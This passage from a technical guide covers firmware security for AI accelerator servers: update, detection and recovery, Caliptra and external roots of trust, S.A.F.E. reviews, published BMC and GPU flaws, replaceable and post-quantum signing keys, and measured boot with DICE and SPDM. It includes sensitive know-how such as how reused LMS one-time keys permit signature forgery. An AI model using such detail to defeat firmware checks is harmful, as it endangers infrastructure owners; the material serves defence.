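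Settings also need a backup, but it is harder to tell which copy is good. A device may treat its settings as "known good" after it has restarted successfully with them, but a harmful setting, such as enabled debugging, would pass this test too. A device also must not rely on a recovery policy stored among the settings it is trying to repair. Regenscheid suggests a fixed order that needs no policy, in which the device tries the last good settings, then an earlier saved copy, then a copy on the company's network, and finally the factory defaults.

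These requirements end when the firmware and settings are good again. If the malicious image in the example had run, it might have copied model weights or keys, and the owner would have had to deal with that separately. The owner can use attestation to confirm that the card has started version 1.4.

### Boot code inside the chip, and root-of-trust chips outside it

Accelerator makers have to decide where to put these functions. The example card depended on a boot program fixed in the chip. Regenscheid asks manufacturers to weigh the protection a fixed program offers against the inability to repair it. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching*, from an open-source project that designs root-of-trust hardware, proposes a compromise in which the manufacturer stores small corrections in fuses, bits that can be set only once. The manufacturer could do this in the factory, or in the field if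 the product allows it. Any such mechanism can alter the root of trust, so it needs as much protection as the boot program.

According to the same proposal, chips made with the most advanced manufacturing processes may not be able to include flash memory, a physical limit that matters for accelerators. Their main firmware then has to come from a separate flash chip or another device, and the boot program has to check it when it arrives.

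The root of trust can also be in a separate chip on the circuit board. *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations* gives the example of a Lattice FPGA and explains that many customers add an FPGA or CPLD because processor microcode, a low-level program inside the processor, can protect only a limited part of the platform. According to Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*, the system stops the boot if a check fails and can restore a known good or "golden" image from secured memory. The seven external roots of trust in the DGX B300 are also separate components, but NVIDIA's firmware listing doesn't show which of the three functions each one performs.

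A separate chip can protect parts that lack their own root of trust, and a server maker can add the chip without redesigning the accelerator. But the connection between the chips is exposed, and according to CHIPS Alliance, an attacker with physical access and reasonable skill can bypass a separate chip's detection. A root of trust inside the accelerator is much harder to reach. Either placement can work against remote attackers, but the choice matters more if the owner suspects someone with physical access.

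### Caliptra and OpenPRoT

Caliptra is a free design for a root of trust that chip makers build into their own processors, accelerators, network cards and drives. It began in the Open Compute Project (OCP), where data-center companies share hardware designs. CHIPS Alliance now maintains the code and intends chip makers to use it without modification.

Each time the chip starts, Caliptra's boot program checks Caliptra's own firmware. Slightly simplified, it takes these steps:

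1. It compares a hash of the manufacturer's public keys with the hash in the chip's fuses, and does the same for the owner's keys if the owner has set those fuses.
2. It confirms that the manufacturer hasn't revoked the key in use.
3. It verifies one signature from the manufacturer and one from the owner.
4. It hashes both parts of the firmware and compares the results with the values that the signatures cover.
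5. It compares the security version number with the minimum in the fuses.

The two signatures correspond to Regenscheid's distinction between authentic and authorized firmware. The manufacturer's signature shows that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's shows that the owner has approved it. If the owner hasn't set the fuses, the boot program has no fixed owner key to check against, so the owner's signature does little to restrict which firmware can run. Caliptra still includes the owner's key in its attestation, so a verifier can notice an unexpected one.

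The last step is the rollback check from the example. Nobody can reset a fuse, so each chip can raise its count only a limited number of times. CHIPS Alliance requires room for a count of at least 64. Raising it once a month would use up 64 steps in a little over five years, so manufacturers have to save increases for serious security holes. A manufacturer that handles rollback elsewhere can turn off Caliptra's check with another fuse. A customer should therefore ask whether the check is on, as well as whether the chip has Caliptra.

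These checks apply to Caliptra's own firmware, which is a small part of what an accelerator runs. For the rest, the basic design, Caliptra Core, takes measurements, and the chip maker has to build detection from them. Other components also do most of the work of update and recovery. For example, if Caliptra's firmware fails the signature check, Caliptra notifies the rest of the chip that it needs recovery, and another component has to perform it. CHIPS Alliance argues that this doesn't weaken protection against physical attackers, since they could easily disable update and recovery whichever component handled them.

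Version 2 added a larger design, the Caliptra Subsystem, which includes the missing functions. Another device on the platform, typically a BMC or something similar, sends the firmware to the chip at startup. Caliptra checks its own firmware first, then a signed list covering the other firmware, and then authorizes each remaining piece. The chip receives the first pieces through an interface that OCP defined for recovery. CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* lists preparing this interface as one of the three main jobs of the boot program in the subsystem's second controller. With this design, the example card could receive good firmware at startup even if both regions of its flash were useless. But a chip that gets all its firmware this way can't start if the BMC doesn't send any.

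| Design | Update | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra Core | Checks only its own firmware | Checks its own firmware and measures the rest | Requests it from other components |
| Caliptra Subsystem | Included | Checks its own firmware and authorizes the rest | Included, through the OCP interface |
| Separate root-of-trust chip | Depends on the product | Included, but weaker against physical attack | Can restore a stored good image |

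OpenPRoT is a related open-source project for the root of trust of a whole platform, so it could in principle fill the role that Caliptra Core leaves to other components. Its documentation is too incomplete to judge that yet. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* endorses the three functions of SP 800-193, but as of June 2026 its two subsections on how the project would provide them, for the root of trust itself and for connected devices, contained only "TBD".

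### Who checks the claims

NIST doesn't test products against SP 800-193, so a customer has to rely on the manufacturer or find an outside reviewer. The main review program for data-center firmware is OCP's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), which Microsoft and Google helped set up in 2023. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a Microsoft blog post, explains that before S.A.F.E., many data-center operators hired their own experts to review a manufacturer's firmware, and other customers didn't get the results. Under S.A.F.E., an approved company does the review and produces a short public report.

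A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains the process from the point of view of NCC Group, a security company that performs these reviews. The reviewers first work out which attacks the product should withstand. The review then has up to three scopes, each building on the one before. Scope 1 looks for flaws that could compromise a single component, often by reading the source code. Scope 2 covers how components interact. Scope 3 covers resistance to physical attack and can include laboratory tests.

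A report's value depends heavily on the scope of the review. In one recent Scope 3 review, Kondziela and colleagues tried to disturb a device's main chip so that it would skip secure boot's firmware checks, and they quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. A Scope 1 review of the same device could have found nothing wrong with the code.

The reviewers publish their results only at the manufacturer's request, but the manufacturer must publish the short report to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement. That report may list unresolved problems. The endorsement covers one firmware version of one product, and a review of the next version concentrates on the changes. So a customer needs to check that the report matches the firmware version installed on the machine.

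A newer OCP program, S.O.L.I.D., sets design requirements, which may make S.A.F.E. results easier to interpret. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a S.A.F.E. review of a product designed for S.O.L.I.D. can confirm that the product meets those requirements. Without them, a S.A.F.E. report mainly shows that a review took place and what the reviewers found.

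There is little public information about accelerators themselves. Bryankel named AMD as one of the first companies to prototype the publication of a short report, for its Instinct MI300X GPUs, in October 2023. This is evidence of an outside review, but not a claim that the MI300X meets all the requirements for update, detection and recovery. NVIDIA's release notes for the GB200 NVL72, a rack-scale AI system, mention a bundle for recovering GPU firmware, so NVIDIA supports at least some form of recovery there. Neither source gives customers enough information to check these products against each requirement in SP 800-193.

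Caliptra has had more scrutiny. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists S.A.F.E. audits of its hardware design, boot program and firmware. NCC Group (2023) examined, among other things, whether an attacker could make Caliptra silently drop a measurement and whether its defenses against deliberate electrical faults were sound. Anyone can also read the code. But the specification doesn't cover the physical protection of the finished chip or how a manufacturer integrates Caliptra into it, so each accelerator that uses Caliptra still needs its own review.

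The same caution applies to BMC firmware. AMI, a large supplier, completed a S.A.F.E. review of its MegaRAC Community Edition in 2024, but that review does not cover everything AMI sells under the MegaRAC name. Separately, AMI has announced that its MegaRAC firmware passes two sets of NVIDIA compliance tests for the GB200 and GB300 NVL72.

### Flaws in shipping products

BMCs have been a weak point. They can install firmware on other parts and work even when the server is off, so an attacker who controls one can do a lot of damage. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that NVIDIA's security researchers found in BMC firmware used in data centers. The researchers wrote working exploits for nine of them.

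The most serious public case is a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC SPx, a different product from the Community Edition. The security company Eclypsium disclosed in March 2025 that an attacker could bypass the BMC's login, and in June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. One of the affected machines was HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. In NIST's terms, the flaw defeated authorization, because the BMC gave an attacker administrator access without a valid login. It didn't by itself defeat signature checks on other devices, such as a GPU that checks its own updates.

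The Supermicro flaws went further, because they affected the signature check. In January 2025 Supermicro fixed an earlier flaw of this kind that NVIDIA's researchers had reported. In September the security company Binarly disclosed that attackers could get around the fix, and that a second flaw had a similar effect. An attacker with administrator access to the BMC could install firmware that Supermicro hadn't signed. Protection and detection are supposed to fail independently, but Binarly found that the second flaw also defeated the BMC's root of trust, which should have caught the altered firmware at startup.

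In November 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council passed on a warning about NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer. A critical flaw in the SROOT component let privileged users reach protected areas of the main chip. If SROOT is part of the chip's root of trust, as its name suggests, the flaw broke the rule that host software must not be able to interfere with a root of trust. NVIDIA fixed this flaw and 13 others, according to BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform*.

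| Flaw | Disclosed | Affected product | Requirement it defeated | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-54085 | March 2025 | AMI MegaRAC SPx | An administrator must authorize changes | AMI patch, which server makers then had to distribute |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | Supermicro BMC firmware, including for the X12STW board | Only signed updates, with no bypass | New BMC firmware |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | Supermicro BMC firmware, including for the X13SEM-F board | Only signed updates, and a check before the code runs | New BMC firmware |
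| CVE-2025-33187 | November 2025 | NVIDIA DGX Spark | Host software must not interfere with a root of trust | DGX OS release OTA0 |

Recovery can also fail without an attacker. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the GB200 NVL72 warned that updating GPU firmware with the recovery bundle in release 1.3.2 might fail because the package didn't pass its integrity check. Rejecting such a package is the safe choice, but an owner who needed that bundle to repair a GPU would have been unable to use it. Operators should try a recovery on a spare machine before they depend on it, and again when the firmware release changes.

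## Choose signing keys and algorithms that can be replaced

The example card rejected the malicious images because the attacker couldn't produce a valid signature. An attacker could produce one by stealing the manufacturer's private key or finding a way to forge signatures without it. A software vendor can respond to either by sending out new keys or a new algorithm, but a chip maker often can't, because the key and algorithm used in the chip's first check were fixed before it left the factory.

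### What the manufacturer fixes at the factory

If the boot code that checks signatures is part of the silicon and handles only ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve algorithm, the chip's first check will use ECDSA for as long as the chip is in service. The public key, or its hash, is often just as permanent because it is stored in fuses. Firmware that runs later can use a newer algorithm to check whatever it loads, but an attacker who can forge the first signature can replace that firmware too.

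SP 800-193 requires firmware updates to be signed with an approved algorithm that has at least 112 bits of strength, meaning that the best known attack takes about 2^112 operations or more. RSA with a 2,048-bit key just meets this requirement. By the usual estimates, ECDSA has 128 bits of strength with the P-256 curve and 192 with P-384. A new attack can lower these numbers without any change to the chip. SP 800-193 was published before NIST approved any post-quantum signatures, so its 112-bit rule doesn't require them.

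A device that can update its store of public keys must authenticate each update, normally with a signature from a key it already accepts, unless someone at the machine performs a secure local update. If the key store is fixed, an attacker can't change it, but the manufacturer can't replace a key whose private half leaks. An updatable store allows that replacement, but a thief with the current private key could use the same mechanism to install their own key and lock the manufacturer out.

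Caliptra's designers chose something in between. The manufacturer commits to several public keys at the factory, up to four for ECDSA and 32 for LMS (a post-quantum algorithm), and can later revoke a key by setting a fuse. It can keep the spare private keys offline and switch to one if the key in daily use is stolen, but spare ECDSA keys don't protect against a weakness in ECDSA itself.

### When a signing key leaks

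In 2023 a ransomware group stole data from the computer maker MSI and published it. Binarly found two kinds of private key in the leak. One kind signed firmware updates for 57 products. The other kind, which affected more than 100 products, was for Boot Guard, the Intel feature that would have stopped LoJax.

MSI could replace a leaked update key by releasing firmware with a new public key, although each owner had to install it. The hash of its Boot Guard key was in fuses on each machine, so no update could remove it, and an owner who wanted that protection back needed different hardware. MSI advised customers to download firmware only from its website, which helps against a fake download but not against an attacker who already has administrator access. Rollback protection doesn't help either, because whoever has the key can give a malicious image any version number.

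PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in 2024, was easier to repair. Hundreds of computer models, including some from Supermicro, had shipped with a Secure Boot test key from AMI labeled "DO NOT TRUST", and its private half had leaked. The key was in rewritable storage, so manufacturers could replace it with a firmware update and owners could enroll their own, but someone still had to change it on every affected machine. If the leaked key had been in the fuses of an accelerator, an operator with 1,000 eight-GPU servers would have had to replace 8,000 accelerators.

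### Post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could work out an RSA or ECDSA private key from the public key. No such computer exists yet, but a chip bought now may still be in service when one does. NIST has approved several *post-quantum* signature algorithms, which should withstand quantum computers. SP 800-208 covers LMS and XMSS, which use only hash functions. FIPS 204 covers ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The table gives typical versions for firmware, with sizes in bytes.

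| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Images one key can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | No fixed limit |
| LMS (height 15, 192-bit hash) | 48 | 1,620 | 32,768 |
| XMSS (height 16, 256-bit hash) | 68 | 2,692 | 65,536 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | No fixed limit |

Even the largest signature is tiny next to a firmware image of several megabytes. The public key isn't a serious problem either, since the fuses can hold its hash. The boot program is the harder part, because ML-DSA needs more memory and more complicated code than LMS, whose signature check mostly repeats a hash function that the chip already has. The manufacturer may also be unable to correct a mistake in the ML-DSA code later.

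LMS and XMSS have a different drawback, which is that each key can sign only a limited number of images. An LMS key of height 15 is a set of 2^15 = 32,768 one-time keys. The manufacturer hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains after 15 levels. This top hash is the main part of the public key. To sign an image, the signing machine uses the next one-time key and attaches the 15 hashes that connect it to the top. The chip recomputes the top hash and compares it with the one in the public key.

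At ten images per working day, or about 2,500 a year, the key would last 13 years. If an automated build system used the same key to sign 200 test versions a day, the key would run out in less than six months. Devices that accept only that key could then no longer be updated.

The signing machine must also record which one-time keys it has used. This record is called the key's *state*, and losing track of it can be disastrous. Suppose the machine has used every key up to number 499 when its disk fails, and an administrator restores a backup that lists number 480 as the next unused key. The machine then signs 20 new images with keys 480 to 499, all of which it has already used to sign something else.

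A one-time signature treats the image's hash as a row of digits, from 0 to 15 in this version, and reveals a secret value for each digit. Anyone can hash that value to get the value for a higher digit, but can't work backward to a lower one. The signature also covers the digits of a checksum, which falls when any digit of the hash is raised, so a forger with only one signature can't use it to sign a different image. Two signatures from the same key let the forger start from the lower digit in each position. If one has a 9 and the other a 4, the forger can produce any digit from 4 to 15. The forger can then make small changes to a malicious image until every digit of its hash and checksum is one the forger can produce, and the chip will accept the resulting signature.

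SP 800-208 therefore requires manufacturers to generate and use these keys inside hardware modules that don't export them. This rules out ordinary backups, so if a module breaks, its unused one-time keys are lost. A manufacturer needs to plan for that before it makes the chip, for example by including public keys from several modules.

ML-DSA avoids the need to manage state, but its mathematics has been studied for less time than hash functions have. Anthropic recently published theoretical weaknesses in ML-DSA and ML-KEM, a related encryption algorithm. Exploiting them would almost certainly take a quantum computer and an enormous amount of computing power, according to *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026). NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Hash-based signatures still seem the more cautious choice for a key that nobody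 can replace, if the manufacturer can manage state reliably.

### Which roots of trust can check them

Caliptra is the clearest public example for accelerators. Version 1 checks ECDSA P-384 signatures on its own firmware and can also require LMS signatures if the chip maker enables this with a fuse. Version 2 requires both a valid ECDSA signature and a valid LMS or ML-DSA-87 signature, so a forger would need to defeat both algorithms rather than just the weaker one.

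OpenTitan's boot program supports another approved algorithm, SLH-DSA, which is hash-based but doesn't require the signer to track state. Its signatures are larger, and the National Security Agency (NSA) doesn't include it in its approved suite. An accelerator gets this support only if its maker builds OpenTitan into it or uses a separate OpenTitan chip.

It is hard to find out which firmware signature algorithms a particular GPU can check. NVIDIA's firmware listing for the DGX B300 gives version numbers but not signature algorithms, and the algorithms could differ among the GPUs, the network cards and the seven external roots of trust. "Supports post-quantum cryptography" in a data sheet might refer only to encrypted connections. A buyer should ask which algorithms the first boot program can check, and whether the manufacturer has turned on the post-quantum check in the units it ships.

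### Transition dates

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's timetable in October 2026. It deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms at every approved key size after 2030, which means that organizations may still use them but accept some risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). NIST will disallow quantum-vulnerable algorithms after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). The NSA has a separate schedule, CNSA 2.0, for national security systems.

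| Date | Applies to | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | National security systems | New purchases must generally comply with CNSA 2.0 |
| 2030 | National security systems | Firmware signing must use only CNSA 2.0 algorithms: LMS, XMSS or ML-DSA-87 |
| After 2030 | Users of NIST standards | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms |
| 2031 | Federal agencies | Milestone for post-quantum signatures (2030 for key establishment) |
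| After 2035 | Users of NIST standards | NIST disallows RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms |

These dates may move earlier. On December 3, NIST told CyberScoop that it was planning a "more aggressive" timeline for retiring the older algorithms, Johnson reported. Chip makers have less time than the table suggests, because an accelerator designed in 2027 may go on sale in 2029 and remain in use well after 2031.

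### The weaknesses that AI companies found in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to the statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The same day, the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum algorithms.

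Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI followed with a joint statement on December 5. Each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to Anthropic's work on lattices. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

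Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms, which *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) still described as undisclosed on December 7. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) noted on December 6 that it was also unclear whether the discoveries weaken those algorithms slightly or break them. Soghoian also cited a Reuters report that the NSA had stopped the labs' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work.

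The NSA advises operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 but allows RSA and P-384 for now. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from this that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with large keys.

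Google then announced, without giving a reason, that from March 15, 2027, its Chrome browser will stop accepting P-256 keys from certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, noted that Chrome will continue to accept RSA-2048 keys from these authorities, although RSA-2048 was supposed to be weaker than P-256. This makes Valsorda's reading more likely, but it doesn't show how much an attack would cost.

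### Chips already in service

Chrome will still accept P-256 keys from individual websites. Breaking one site's key lets an attacker impersonate that site, while breaking a certificate authority's key lets them impersonate many. A firmware-signing key is more like an authority's key, because the same one may cover every unit of a product. Even an expensive attack could be worthwhile if it worked on 100,000 accelerators. The attacker wouldn't need to steal anything, because the public key isn't secret.

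So an owner whose accelerators rely on P-256 alone has reason to worry. The announcements are less worrying for P-384 and RSA-3072, although Valsorda considers both only a stopgap. LMS and ML-DSA appear unaffected. Many TPMs have a related problem with their attestation keys, because most models older than a couple of years support only RSA-2048 and P-256, according to Garrett.

An attacker who forges a signature still has to deliver the firmware, so an owner who can't change the chip's algorithm can restrict who may send updates, starting with the BMC, and monitor for unexpected updates. A separate root-of-trust chip that can check post-quantum signatures could also guard against remote attackers by inspecting firmware before the accelerator loads it.

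In its December advice, the NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. An operator ordering accelerators now should therefore get the manufacturer's answers about algorithms, spare keys and revocation in writing before paying.

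## Record what the server and its accelerators started

A signature check lets an accelerator run any firmware version that its manufacturer has approved and nobody has blocked. The owner may later need to know which version ran, for instance because a newly discovered flaw affects only one release. Measured boot records this in the TPM for the motherboard, but accelerators start their own firmware and need their own way to report what they started.

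### How the TPM builds its record

Bartock and colleagues call the first code that takes a measurement the *core root of trust for measurement*. On the example server, this is the program fixed in the processor. When the server restarts, the TPM sets its boot registers to a fixed starting value. The first program then sends the TPM a hash of the UEFI firmware, and each later program sends a hash of the next one.

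Each program has to send the hash before it hands over control. Otherwise the next program could run first and interfere with its own measurement.

The TPM doesn't need a separate register for each hash. It *extends* a register by combining the register's old value with the new measurement:

new = H(old || measurement)

The symbol || means joining two values end to end. Regenscheid and Scarfone give this formula in the unfinished draft of SP 800-155. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation for a widely used open-source version of UEFI firmware, explains that extending is the only way to change one of these registers before the next restart. The register stays the same size however many measurements it receives.

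In this simplified example, each measurement has three decimal digits instead of the 64 hexadecimal digits of a real SHA-256 value. A toy rule replaces H. It multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The UEFI firmware's measurement is 412, the boot loader's is 785 and the operating system's is 236. An altered boot loader has the measurement 518.

| | Normal start | Altered boot loader | Last two in the wrong order |
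|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| After the first measurement | 412 (adds 412) | 412 (adds 412) | 412 (adds 412) |
| After the second | 021 (adds 785) | 754 (adds 518) | 472 (adds 236) |
| After the third | 299 (adds 236) | 498 (adds 236) | 201 (adds 785) |

The second column ends with a different value from the first, even though the operating system is the same, because each result depends on all the earlier measurements. The third column has the same three measurements as the first but in a different order, so it also ends with a different value.

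The altered boot loader measures the operating system, so it can send a false measurement. Under the toy rule, it could send 037 instead of 236, which would bring the register to 299 and hide the attack. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number. The altered loader can still send the expected measurement for an operating system it has also altered. It can't remove its own measurement, so a verifier can detect the first bad component but shouldn't trust the measurements that come after it.

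### Several registers and an event log

A typical TPM has 24 registers, and TianoCore lists what goes into each. Registers 0 to 7 are for the platform's firmware, and registers 8 to 15 are for the operating system. Of the firmware registers, the even-numbered ones are mostly for code and the odd-numbered ones for settings. For example, register 0 covers the computer maker's firmware, and register 2 covers code from other companies, such as the expansion ROM on an add-in card. Knowing which register holds an unexpected value therefore helps narrow down the cause.

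The firmware leaves out serial numbers and information that changes at every start, such as the time and the fan speed, because including them would give identical servers different register values. Even so, Regenscheid and Scarfone observed in 2011 that computers of the same make and model produced different measurements, even for firmware components that should not vary.

A final value of 498 instead of 299 shows that something changed, but not what. The *event log* lists and describes each measurement. In the example, it would contain 412, 518 and 236. A verifier can repeat the calculation, get 498 and confirm that the log matches the register. The second entry should have been 785, so the boot loader is the component to investigate.

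The log can be in ordinary memory, where an attacker might edit it, because checking it against the TPM's signed report would reveal the edit. If the attacker changed 518 to 785, the repeated calculation would give 299, not the 498 in the report.

Regenscheid and Scarfone suggest logging more than hashes of code, including which of two firmware copies the computer used and a marker for when the firmware hands over to the operating system. The draft required computers to keep the log in a standard format. The log is useful for routine maintenance as well as for attacks. After a firmware update, for example, an operator might find unexpected register values on 1,000 servers. With only the registers, the operator couldn't separate the effect of the update from that of a simultaneous change in settings.

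The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Integrity Measurement Specification* (2020) took over the draft's requirements. Both documents are for PCs, so neither specifies what an accelerator maker should measure.

### Static and dynamic measurement

The sequence described so far is *static* measurement. It begins when the server restarts, and the same firmware and settings should give the same values every time. Its weakness is that every measurement depends on the first code in the chain, and a lot of firmware runs before the operating system.

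*Dynamic* measurement starts a new chain without a restart. The processor puts itself into a clean, known state, measures a small program and runs it. The results go into a separate group of TPM registers, 17 to 22. Regenscheid and Scarfone describe how this program could then hash the UEFI firmware and reveal tampering that the static chain had missed. They warn that the result may not establish which firmware ran at the last restart or will run at the next one. For instance, an attacker could have restored the original firmware before the measurement.

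This method takes a measurement only when someone starts it, so "dynamic" does not mean continuous monitoring. It gives the host processor a clean state but does not restart the GPUs, which keep running whatever firmware they had. The draft made hardware support for the method optional.

### What the motherboard's TPM misses

A TPM records the hashes that other components send it and cannot inspect a GPU itself. The host processor may measure a card's expansion ROM, but the GPU's own controllers run other firmware, which they load from the GPU's flash memory or get from the driver. The draft only recommended that computer makers allow for measuring expansion ROMs that are not part of the main firmware.

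The division is clear in the documentation for one of NVIDIA's switch trays, which connect GPUs in a rack. Five components on the tray produce signed reports:

| Source of the report | What it covers |
|---|---|
| BMC's external root of trust | BMC firmware |
| FPGA's external root of trust | FPGA configuration file |
| Host processor's external root of trust | UEFI firmware |
| NVSwitch's external root of trust | Switch firmware |
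| TPM | Operating system's boot loaders and some UEFI settings |

The TPM's report contains nothing about the firmware of the switch that the tray exists to house. All five sources sign with ECDSA P-384, so they will need to move to post-quantum algorithms, as firmware signatures will.

Two industry techniques extend measurement to devices like these, and a device can use both. DICE gives a device an identity that depends on its firmware, and SPDM gives the server a standard way to request measurements.

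### DICE: an identity that depends on the firmware

DICE stands for Device Identifier Composition Engine, a design from the Trusted Computing Group. Each chip contains a random secret, U, that is different in every chip. At each restart, the boot program in the chip hashes the first layer of firmware, F₁, and combines the result with the secret:

C₁ = K(U, H(F₁))

K is a one-way function, so nobody can work backward from C₁ to U. The chip then blocks access to U until the next restart. The first layer uses C₁ to create a key pair, and it combines C₁ with the hash of the second layer in the same way:

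C₂ = K(C₁, H(F₂))

The first layer also signs a certificate for the second layer's key and puts the hash of F₂ in it. Then it erases C₁ and starts the second layer.

If an attacker replaces F₂ with malicious firmware, the hash changes, so the malicious firmware gets a different C₂ and a different key. Its certificate also contains the wrong hash. It can sign a report, but not with the genuine version's key, because computing that key requires C₁, which it doesn't have. A TPM protects the record of what started, while DICE makes the signing key depend on what started. DICE needs very little hardware, so it suits small devices without a TPM.

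DICE also limits the damage from some flaws. An attacker who uses a flaw in the genuine F₂ to read C₂ from memory can imitate that version of the firmware. When the manufacturer fixes the flaw, the firmware's hash changes, so the updated device gets a new key. A verifier that no longer accepts the old version will then reject reports signed with the stolen key.

A legitimate update can also change a device's keys, which creates work for operators. The Open Compute Project describes data centers whose owners issue their own certificates for devices. If an update changes an input to a device's identity key, the key pair changes and the owner's certificate no longer applies.

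The ConnectX-8 cards in a DGX B300 are a current example. According to NVIDIA, one certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that can change. The next certificate contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterward, and that certificate's key signs the card's measurements.

### SPDM: asking a device for its measurements

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a protocol from DMTF, an industry group that writes standards for managing computers. NVIDIA (2025) lists the commands that its devices support. A typical exchange has four steps:

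1. The server and the device agree on a version of the protocol and on cryptographic algorithms.
2. The server sends GET_CERTIFICATE, and the device returns a chain of certificates that should lead back to its manufacturer.
3. The server sends CHALLENGE with a random number. The device signs it to prove that it holds the private key for the certificate.
4. The server sends GET_MEASUREMENTS with another random number, and the device returns its measurements with a signature.

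The BMC, which can reach many devices over the server's internal management wires, often makes the request. According to NVIDIA, when the BMC queries one of the company's external roots of trust, the reply covers both the root of trust and the part it protects. As with firmware updates, a compromised BMC could withhold the reply but couldn't alter it without invalidating the signature.

SPDM standardizes the messages but largely leaves the choice of measurements to the device maker. NVIDIA's list for the ConnectX-8 includes a firmware version number, a hash of firmware and a hash of its configuration. Another device could support the same commands and report much less, so a buyer needs the list of measurements as well as a data sheet that lists SPDM support.

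The server also has to check every device. The Open Compute Project's design for checking a server's parts starts by determining which devices are present. If an inventory leaves out one of eight GPUs, the other seven can pass every check while the eighth could be running any firmware.

UEFI firmware can connect this process to the TPM. TianoCore offers prototype code and describes how the firmware collects measurements from SPDM devices at start-up, then extends TPM register 2 with the firmware hashes and register 3 with the settings. One TPM report can then cover the host and its accelerators. But the TPM records only what the UEFI firmware passed on, so a verifier who doesn't trust that firmware still needs the device's own signature.

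### What an NVIDIA GPU measures

Outside researchers have studied NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 more than any other accelerator. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the H100's start-up by intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU and comparing them with patents and other public material. Much of the firmware is secret, so parts of their account are inferences.

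The H100 has several small controllers that start in order. The first has its own boot program, which checks the controller's firmware. If the board has an external root of trust, that also checks the firmware. The driver on the host then sends firmware for a second controller, which manages the GPU. The first controller verifies the initial part of this firmware, and that part verifies the rest. A third controller handles security functions, probably including attestation. The order can vary between generations, and the driver's code suggests that on the newer Blackwell GPUs the third controller can also start the second.

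Some of the GPU's firmware comes from the host's disk at every start. An owner who examined only the flash memory on the GPU board would miss that firmware.

The GPU can store up to 64 measurements in registers that it can extend as a TPM does. It derives the key that signs its reports from a secret in its fuses and certain firmware measurements, which is the same idea as DICE. Hashing all of the GPU's registers and memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA measures a selection. The table combines the report's measurements with additional information about the GPU's state from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the possible results of an attestation check.

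| Item | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|
| VBIOS | The GPU's start-up firmware and its version |
| Firmware from the driver | Code that the host sends to the GPU's controllers |
| Fuses | Permanent hardware settings |
| Selected registers | Whether the GPU finished setting up its confidential mode correctly |
| Secure boot and debugging | Whether each is on or off |
| Identity | The GPU's model and a unique identifier |
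| Switch connections | The GPU's links to NVSwitch chips (optional) |

An owner could use this evidence to confirm that nobody had left debugging on, for example.

A mismatch can occur without an attack. NVIDIA can permanently turn off a faulty memory channel in a Hopper GPU by setting fuses. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements change. NVIDIA warned that drivers before r550.127.05 didn't recognize this change, so attestation could fail on a healthy GPU.

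NVIDIA documents these reports mainly for the GPU's confidential computing mode, which works with a trusted execution environment on the host processor. According to Red Hat (2026), Hopper introduced this mode, and Blackwell and the newer Rubin generation also support it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a customer using Blackwell combines two reports, one from the host processor about the software in the protected virtual machine and one from the GPU. An owner who runs GPUs in the ordinary mode should check which measurements are still available.

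### What the GPU's measurements leave out

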